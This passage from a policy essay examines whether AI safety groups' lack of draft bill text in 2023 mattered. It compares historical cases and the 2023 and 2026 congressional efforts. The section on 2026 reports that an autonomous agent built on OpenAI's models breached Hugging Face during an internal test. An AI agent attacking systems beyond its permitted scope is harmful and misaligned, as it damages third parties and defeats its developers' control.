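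Opponents of abortion went further than keeping drafts ready and persuaded legislatures to pass bans in advance. *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's 1973 decision, prevented states from banning most abortions. In 2005, South Dakota passed a ban that would take effect as soon as the court allowed one. By 24 June 2022, when the court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, 13 states had such "trigger laws".

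South Dakota's ban took effect that day. Those in Texas and Tennessee followed on 25 August, after a waiting period their legislatures had written into them. Nobody had to find a sponsor, schedule a vote or negotiate with the other chamber, the steps that took years for most of the other bills in the table. But state judges blocked several of the bans within weeks, including those in Utah and Wyoming.

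The laws also had flaws that became clear soon after they took effect. The original Idaho and Tennessee laws had no exception for abortions that saved the patient's life, only a defense that doctors could raise after being charged. Both legislatures changed this in 2023. Doctors and hospitals had no practical need to find such problems during the years when the laws were not in effect.

A trigger law needs a legislative majority before the crisis, and AI safety organizations were far from having one in 2023. But a compute threshold set above every existing model works a little like a trigger. Legislators can vote for duties that no company has to meet until it trains a large enough model.

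### The War Department's head start

The War Department had a bill on atomic energy before most Americans knew the atomic bomb existed. General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a private attorney, worked on it with the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The committee's chairman for the discussion suggested sticking to general principles, but members also agreed on details such as giving the new commission's members a daily allowance and no salary, according to Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting*.

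Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, named for its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, on 3 October 1945, eight weeks after Hiroshima. According to Garisto's *December 1945* (2021), it would have put a commission of soldiers and civilians in charge of all atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, testified for it. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* notes that Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, two of the project's most famous physicists, found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings.

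It failed within three months. Many scientists at the project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge thought it gave the military too much power. They also wanted to exchange research freely now that the war was over, according to the Department of Energy. They organized against the bill, several legislators joined them, and Truman withdrew his support. (Their campaign produced the Federation of American Scientists, which decades later published the memo on reporting dangerous AI abilities.)

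Senator Brien McMahon set up a special committee, held daily hearings and introduced a substitute bill on 20 December, 11 weeks after Truman's message. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, Groves disliked the bill's weak security rules, the small role it gave the military and its requirement that commissioners work full time. He thought more eminent people would accept a part-time post. Truman wrote in *Letter to Senator McMahon* that he wanted Congress to act with "utmost speed", and he signed a revised version of the bill on 1 August 1946.

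This case is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the side with the first draft wins. The War Department had a drafted bill, the president's support, famous scientists on its side and intense public attention. Its early start may even have hurt it. The drafters had consulted only a small, secret circle, so thousands of well-informed people first saw what they had to oppose when the bill was published. The drafters had to work in secret until August, but they could have consulted the laboratories' staff in the eight weeks that followed.

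The War Department still got some of what it wanted. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, describes McMahon's initial version as the one that reflected the scientists' views, and Congress changed it a good deal before passing it. The final act put civilians in charge, but it also created a committee to represent the military and allowed the death penalty for some breaches of secrecy. The government kept its monopoly on atomic energy, as it would have under the May-Johnson bill.

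McMahon's bill also shows that drafting after the event can be fast enough. His committee had a single subject, and nearly everyone in Washington agreed that Congress had to pass something.

### What it took to keep a draft alive

Walter Jones's bill survived for 14 years because a congressional committee looked after it. Of the 16 House members who had introduced the 1970s version, six were still in Congress by 1989 and only three were still leading the effort. A bill that depended on one senator's enthusiasm could have disappeared at the next election, but the committee had its own staff and could hold hearings and approve a new version every two years, whoever was president.

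The committee also had to revise the bill repeatedly. The 1976 version limited a tanker owner's liability to $30 million. The limit rose to $40 million in 1983 and $60 million in 1985, while the fund grew from $200 million in total to $1 billion for each spill. The committee changed its position on state funds several times to win over the Senate. It removed two international agreements that the Ford administration had included in its draft, then put them back in 1983. Jones thought the 1989 bill looked "a lot like" its predecessors, but the 1976 text would have provided far too little money after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

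When the bill couldn't pass alone, its supporters attached it to other bills, including three on hazardous waste and two on the budget. This partly worked once, in 1986, when Congress approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to finance the oil fund but not the rules for spending the money. According to NOAA, the fund could not be used until the 1990 act authorized it.

Copeland's food and drug bill also needed supporters outside Congress. FDA officials couldn't legally spend public money on lobbying, so they put together an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products that the old law allowed, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. A reporter named it the "Chamber of Horrors". National women's organizations pressed for the bill for five years, even after compromises that disappointed them. The activists at Consumers Research, who might have been allies, condemned the weaker versions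 and attacked Copeland personally. Cavers thought this discouraged liberal groups from helping. Copeland died four days after Congress finished with the bill, and Cavers attributed his death to overwork.

Most of the people who maintained these drafts worked for the government. The FDA, two congressional committees and the War Department had salaried experts and a permanent reason to care about the subject. Gostin worked at a university, but he wrote his draft at a federal agency's request. The Center for AI Policy, with its staff of four, could perhaps have written a bill earlier, but keeping one current through several Congresses would have taken money and sponsors that it didn't have.

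AI safety groups would also have gained less from starting early. Oil tankers in 1989 worked much as they had in 1975, so an old definition of a spill still applied. A frontier AI bill from 2018 would have described systems quite different from GPT-4, and its drafters would have had to rewrite the central definition every year or two.

### Copied bills in the states

State legislators use ready-made bills far more often than these famous cases suggest. In 2019, reporters from *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity published a computer comparison of nearly a million bills with known model legislation. They found more than 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from models, and more than 2,100 of these had become law.

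That is about one in five. This rate alone doesn't show that copying a bill helps it pass. It would have to be higher than the rate for similar bills that legislators wrote themselves. The reporters searched for matches to model texts they knew about, so they would have missed private drafts and heavily rewritten ones. The true number of borrowed bills is probably higher.

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez used leaked documents from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings companies together with conservative state legislators and supplies the legislators with model bills. He found that legislators relied on the council's bills more when they lacked the time, staff or experience to develop their own. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mainly help allies who are short of resources.

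If the same is true of AI, a model bill should be most useful in part-time legislatures, where a member may have no policy staff. It should matter less in Congress, which has committee experts and drafting lawyers. SB 1047 is a partial exception, since its sponsor, Senator Wiener, worked with outside groups even though California's legislature is full-time and well staffed. But he had decided to write a law before the detailed text existed, so he wasn't using a borrowed bill to make up for a lack of ideas.

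Legislators join the American Legislative Exchange Council, attend its meetings and help approve its model bills, so each bill has potential sponsors before anyone introduces it. A nonprofit that posts a model bill on its website still has to find sponsors.

### The ready bills that never passed

The cases in the table are a biased sample because people who research the history of a law start with one that passed. Suppose advocates keep 100 bills ready for a decade, a crisis arrives for 20 of them, and Congress passes five of those 20. A historian who studies the five laws will find that each had a bill ready, but she will miss the 15 bills that failed despite a crisis. To learn whether having a bill ready helped, she would also have to check crises for which nobody had one. If Congress passed a law after a quarter of those too, the drafts had no effect on whether it acted, though they may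 have affected what the laws contained.

Some bills prepared before a crisis still failed. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Senator Dianne Feinstein had written the federal assault weapons ban that expired in 2004, and her staff had been preparing a new one before the shooting. The Senate rejected the new ban in April 2013 by 60 votes to 40.

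Prepared legislation can also be repealed before the crisis comes. Illinois had declared in the 1970s that it would restore its abortion ban if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*. Legislators repealed that provision in 2017, five years before the Court overturned *Roe*. Discussions of trigger laws rarely mention it because it never took effect.

The Deepwater Horizon spill is closer to a case without a ready bill. The oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and caused a much larger spill than the *Exxon Valdez*. That August, *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, 2010) described a Congress struggling to agree on a response, and Congress never passed an overhaul comparable to the 1990 act. The lack of a ready bill could be one reason, since no bill this time had 14 years of work behind it. But there was also less to fix, because the 1990 act already made spillers pay,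 and the parties were further apart.

The oil bill may be the best evidence, because its supporters kept roughly the same text throughout. They had a bill during three major spills in the 1970s, but Congress passed a comprehensive law only after the spills of 1989, so the difference in outcome can't be due to the text. In 1989, Americans saw the *Exxon Valdez* pollute their own coast on television, and three more spills struck American waters within about a day that June. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, credit the unanimous votes to public concern over these accidents.

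Official histories are also biased. An agency that gained powers from a law has little reason to dwell on the provisions that failed, and people easily remember a story in which years of patient work succeed after a tragedy. Cavers's account is messier, with apple growers and a rival agency winning concessions until the end, but he had helped write the first bill and admitted that he was biased too. A fairer test would take every bill that sponsors reintroduced in, say, three Congresses in a row and track each one through any crises that followed.

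## Whether the lack of drafted text changed the outcome

The claim that missing bill text cost AI safety organizations a law, or at least a better chance of one, has four premises:

1. Lawmakers wanted bill text in 2023.
2. AI safety organizations had none that a congressional office could use.
3. They could have written it in time.
4. Having it would have changed what Congress did.

The dates in the earlier sections are strong evidence that no usable text existed. The claim that this changed the outcome also depends on what Congress would have done with a bill, which is much harder to know.

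### What congressional staff asked for

Most of the evidence that lawmakers wanted text comes from Akash Wasil, who began working on AI governance projects at the Center for AI Safety in March 2023. While helping with the center's comments to a Commerce Department agency on AI accountability, he began to wonder how policymakers would react to a licensing system. He asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice, most of whom had never talked to a congressional staffer. One fairly prominent person told him not to go and meet policymakers. He went anyway, with the center's permission but not at its request.

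In May and June 2023, Akash had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers, he recalls in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue with hath. Many of the staffers had basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build frontier AI. "Lots of people asked me if I had draft legislation," he says. They wanted a short version of his licensing plan, written like a bill, and he didn't have one. He would bring one if he did it again, because he thinks staffers take a visitor with draft legislation more seriously.

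Wasil mostly met mid-level and junior staff (legislative assistants and legislative correspondents), along with a few legislative directors. Most offices had no time or wish to lead on AI. About 10% told him that their member was considering introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. That is five to seven offices if every meeting was with a different one. He counted about four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. He warns that it is hard to judge how well a meeting went because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors.

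A commenter who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 was more skeptical. The commenter wrote that the least powerful offices are the easiest to get into, that their staff are there to make visitors feel heard, and that the real negotiation happens around committee chairs, whom Wasil hadn't mentioned. Wasil agreed in his reply that a chair can often keep a bill from leaving committee. So some of the requests for draft legislation may have been politeness rather than real interest. But the commenter also thought the demand for text was real, writing that staffers get annoyed when people bring them a new problem and expect them to think of the solution, and that they want outsiders to hand over a finished product.

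Lawmakers' interest in a frontier AI bill was probably real in half a dozen offices. The only public account of conversations with them is one man's recollection, but Blumenthal and Hawley were writing a licensing framework in the summer of 2023, so at least two senators wanted something of the kind. Interest from half a dozen offices roughly fits Hall and Deardorff's theory, in which lobbyists can help only the few legislators who already want to act. It would still have been enough to introduce a bill, which needs only one sponsor.

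### What the groups could have handed over

Nobody seems to have had a licensing bill to give Wasil. The Center for AI Policy launched in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, according to Green-Lowe, who later ran it. There is no public sign of its draft text before late August, and the center didn't formally release the complete bill until April 2024. After his own meetings, Wasil helped with some of the drafting when Thomas Larsen was starting the center.

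In May he had an unfinished response to the Commerce Department agency, due on 6 June. It ended up more than 20 pages long, which he later thought was far too much. About halfway through his meetings, he started bringing a printed page that introduced the Center for AI Safety and summarized its regulatory ideas. That page was probably the most useful thing he had for a staffer who wanted to start work on a bill, but it listed ideas rather than bill text.

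Some other group could have had a private draft, but Wasil's experience makes this less likely. He worked at one of the best-known organizations in the field and had consulted many insiders, so he was an obvious person to send a draft licensing bill to. He came to think that people overestimate how much secret work goes on with Congress. "I don't think anyone has the ball," he says. However, there were rumors that he was acting on his own, and somebody with a draft might not have trusted a newcomer with it.

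In 2025, Green-Lowe wrote that neither Congress nor any other organization had yet matched the center's model bill. He was appealing for donations at the time, and he did not account for California's SB 1047, a complete bill on frontier AI. But if his claim was even roughly true in 2025, a second group is unlikely to have had a comparable federal bill in the spring of 2023.

### Whether they could have written it sooner

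Green-Lowe blames the field's priorities. He argued in 2025 that it had at least three researchers for every advocate, so good ideas piled up with nobody to draft them or take them to decision-makers. He considers drafting itself cheap, since a textbook on legislative style costs $50, free guides are online, a language model can check the result, and Congress's own lawyers will fix the formatting.

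He also thinks drafting teaches people things that research doesn't. Staffers kept asking which department would run the office his center wanted to create. To answer them, the center studied the organization charts of three departments and talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that many people would have picked to run the office. The center learned that the institute didn't want any enforcement work, which no literature review would have uncovered.

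The three-to-one ratio is Green-Lowe's own figure for 2025, and he had an interest in making the imbalance look bad. The better evidence for 2023 is that most of Wasil's advisers had never met a congressional staffer. Both suggest that the field did a lot of thinking but not much lobbying.

The thinking may not have produced anything worth drafting. Muehlhauser had collected a dozen policy ideas by April 2023 but didn't know of any that anyone had worked out well enough to implement. A commenter on Akash and hath's dialogue knew of one person in AI safety who had been gaining influence in government but quit because the AI governance community had nothing for the federal government to do. People in the thread disagreed about what changed in 2023. One explanation was that researchers had finally done enough work on strategy to know what to ask for. Another was that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made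 officials start asking, and researchers then published the thoughts they already had. If the second explanation is right, the ideas were no more mature in May 2023 than a year earlier.

A reader of Green-Lowe's list of eleven neglected policies objected that a healthy field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because some attractive ideas turn out to be impractical or harmful and are better dropped early. The reader, who admitted not being a policy professional, thought only four of the eleven were clearly good. Green-Lowe didn't mind having five or ten ideas for every draft, but he objected that people spent five to ten times as much time proposing ideas as drafting them, and that nobody was responsible for choosing which ones to take further.

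The two hardly disagree, and licensing would have passed most sensible filters in May 2023 anyway, since the head of OpenAI had just suggested it to the Senate. Drafting also filters proposals. The Center for AI Policy's first definition of frontier AI was discredited within days of publication because readers could check its numbers.

The center's own history is the best reason to doubt that a licensing bill was easy to write. The center formally released a complete bill about ten months after its launch. For most of its first year it had five or fewer full-time employees, and much of the original team left soon after the first professionals arrived that winter. At the same pace, a group would have had to start in about July 2022 to have the bill ready for Wasil's first meetings. That was before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people in the field still believed they would look crazy if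 they talked to policymakers about extinction.

AI safety groups could have had some legislative text drafted in the spring of 2023, but having the full statute that Wasil's staffers were asking about ready by then would have taken unusual foresight. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their two short passages on Section 230 less than a month after Altman's testimony. An AI safety organization that hired one experienced drafter in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, could probably have had a few pages on registration or liability by June. With several lawyers, it might have had a full licensing bill by September, when the two senators released their framework.

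### What a ready bill could have done in 2023

An interested member of Congress didn't strictly need a bill from outside, because the Office of the Legislative Counsel could have drafted one. If that were the only consideration, the lack of outside text could hardly have mattered.

Frontier AI bills took longer than this would suggest. According to Green-Lowe, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King published a two-page framework in April 2024 and had a bill eight months later. Blumenthal and Hawley took two years to get from their licensing framework to a bill on testing advanced AI, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. All six had free access to professional drafters. They may have lacked answers to the twenty or so policy questions that a framework leaves open, and a good outside bill would have suggested answers to most of them. Or they may have been waiting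 for colleagues to show more interest, in which case a finished bill would not have sped them up. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

Drafting text too early can also do harm by committing a sponsor to a bad definition, such as the center's from August 2023. One remedy is to let an agency revise the numbers. A critic of the center's 2025 bill complained that a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP would eventually cover too many models, or miss dangerous ones trained with less computation. Green-Lowe pointed to a clause that lets the agency's head update the technical thresholds when training methods improve. Such a clause works reasonably well in a law already in force, but it helps less in a pending bill, because opponents will quote the number in the text and ignore the clause.

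Critics will quote other clauses as well, as the center found in 2024 when they attacked the emergency powers in its draft. A framework is safer because it contains so little to attack. But anyone who wants a law will eventually have to face such attacks, and it is better to drop a bad clause before a sponsor has staked her reputation on it.

A more serious problem is that any bill was unlikely to pass. Wasil, who wished he had brought a draft, also concluded that it is "very hard to get Congress to do anything", mostly for boring reasons. A bill can fail at many points, and in 2023 it needed support from both parties because Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House. Bennet's bill for a digital regulator was already written, but it never left committee.

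The Center for AI Policy's later work is the closest thing to a direct test. By spring 2025, it had held 406 congressional meetings, and its model bill had been public for more than a year. Green-Lowe reports that three fairly senior members accepted the center's edits to their own bills. He describes changes such as giving a safety office more power and keeping its officials financially independent. He won't name the members, which is normal in Washington but means that nobody can check his account. None of the three bills passed. He blamed a historically unproductive Congress, but a critic replied that many bills had become law that session as parts of larger packages.

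This is an imperfect test because the center was small, it arrived after the initial excitement, and its bill was more ambitious than most members wanted. But a licensing bill in May 2023 would have faced the same divided Congress with an even less experienced group behind it, so its chances of becoming federal law would have been very low.

Smaller effects are more plausible. If a draft had been ready, one of Wasil's half-dozen interested offices might have introduced a licensing bill in the autumn of 2023. Introducing a bill achieves little by itself, but lawyers, companies and civil liberties groups would have argued about actual clauses that year, and the people drafting the next version would have had their objections half a year earlier.

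Early text might also have improved later laws. Legislators reuse ideas and wording even from texts that failed or lapsed, as they did with SB 1047 and the executive order's compute threshold. A careful definition published by the summer of 2023 would have had a fair chance of ending up in some later laws. But legislators would have been just as likely to copy a careless definition, and those in several states might now be trying to remove it.

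Wasil thinks most of the value of his trip came from finding out which staffers were sympathetic. He later introduced several of them to Larsen. He did this without a bill, so outsiders could gain some things from the open-mindedness of 2023 without drafted text.

### The bills that existed before the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This time, several lawmakers already had bill text.

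| Text | Public since | Who was behind it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Not passed |
| American Leadership in AI Act | 27 April 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Lieu | No committee vote by 26 November 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | 4 June 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with four others in support | Split into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September |
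| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure | The same six members | In committee; Trahan was rewriting it in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Representatives Lieu and Moran | In committee on 26 November |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying them. It builds on the 2023 framework but replaces the licensing body with testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the American Leadership in AI Act as a package of more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for AI whistleblowers.

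The Great American AI Act was the broadest of the three earlier texts. Obernolte and Trahan negotiated it between themselves. Both sit on the House subcommittee that handles commerce, but neither holds a leadership position on the full committee, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Besides its rules for frontier developers, the draft would give the Commerce Department's AI testing center a basis in law and authorize $100 million a year for it, FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. The sponsors released the draft for comment before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

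House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft on the day it came out. Its *STATEMENT* (2026) claimed that many outside groups agreed that the document "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Other critics objected mainly to the three-year block on state laws about AI development. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labor unions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation both opposed it, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

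The draft did become a target, as sceptics of early text would expect, but its supporters thought it also got better. Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the larger draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving it.

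The nonprofit Fathom was one clear outside influence on the FRONTIER Act. It had spent years arguing that the government should license private organizations to verify AI companies' safety work, and the bill would set up such a system. Fathom thanked the sponsors for inviting scrutiny and making substantive improvements. It doesn't claim to have written any of the bill, and it was still asking for changes, such as more ways for the government to step in before a catastrophe is imminent.

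### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

The companies offered Congress proposals that June, not bills. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, two days before the Obernolte-Trahan draft. In it, OpenAI asks Congress to turn the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into a national standard and then override the states, to strengthen the Commerce Department's testing center, and to prepare the country for AI-assisted attacks.

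Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined what each provision of the blueprint would need in order to work. OpenAI wants the government to evaluate models for "severe risk" before release but never defines the term, which the sections on whistleblowers and liability also depend on. The evaluators couldn't block a release. If they missed a deadline, the company could go ahead without them, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the center's staffing. The blueprint offers a single principle on liability for severe harm but no standard that a court could apply.

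On the four-level scale, this is a framework, with roughly the same kinds of gap as the Blumenthal-Hawley document of 2023. Khan found that OpenAI had specified the override of state law far more fully than the methods of measurement, the definitions and the auditing bodies on which everything else depends. She warns that Congress could override working state laws years before the federal replacement was ready. A legislator who built a bill from the blueprint would have the clause that companies want most nearly drafted, but would have to work out the rest herself.

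Transparency provisions are the exception. Khan considers them the readiest to enact, because Congress could copy the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 and the reports that companies already publish. Here too, legislators' earlier drafting would make later drafting easier.

Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. It proposed a much stricter policy, with testing modeled on aviation safety and government power to block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. Somebody else would still have to turn either framework into a statute. Obernolte and Trahan had meanwhile produced 269 pages of legal text, so Congress was ahead of the companies in drafting in June 2026. In May 2023, neither Congress nor the companies had a licensing bill.

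### What happened after the breach

Having text ready did speed up the first step, introducing a bill. Representative Erin Houchin and her colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which Houchin cited that day as a reason for the act. They could move that quickly on a bipartisan bill covering audits and incident reports because they had been working from a public draft since June.

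The AI Kill Switch Act appeared on the same day. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow down or shut off a frontier system after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and Moran probably wrote most of it before the disclosure too, because it might not have applied to the incident that made it newsworthy. The bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and systems that the company offers to others. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was in an internal test and used a model that OpenAI hadn't released, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

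The FRONTIER Act would have fitted better, since it would have let the Commerce Department restrict a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Two sponsors with drafted bills can therefore benefit from the same attention, even though only one may have anticipated the kind of accident that occurred.

Progress slowed after introduction. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so it was split up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was with the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he said. The day before, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats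 had asked the speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

A lack of drafted text caused none of these delays. Members who had no bill in July wrote one. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it alongside two other bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. If a senator and a representative can introduce a bill within two months of a breach, having one ready beforehand saves two months at most, and by late September Congress had already taken longer than that without holding a floor vote.

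The obstacle was disagreement, above all over state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill to override only state laws weaker than the bill itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

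Each version gave people a specific clause to dispute, and the clause changed, which an optimist could take as a sign that the system works. But President Trump will still be in office when the new majorities arrive in January, and in June the White House was skeptical of anything that would impose strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The parties may end up with a better text that is less likely to be signed.

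The 2026 bill is probably the most informative comparison for 2023. Its sponsors, who came from both parties, had a detailed frontier AI bill, a real incident to cite and voters who cared, but the bill was still in committee four months after they introduced it. Lawmakers in 2023 had none of these, so it would be odd to single out the lack of a bill as the reason nothing passed.

Trahan's office published a section-by-section summary of her new version on 19 November. Ten days later, it had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, was drafting a separate bill on testing and audits.
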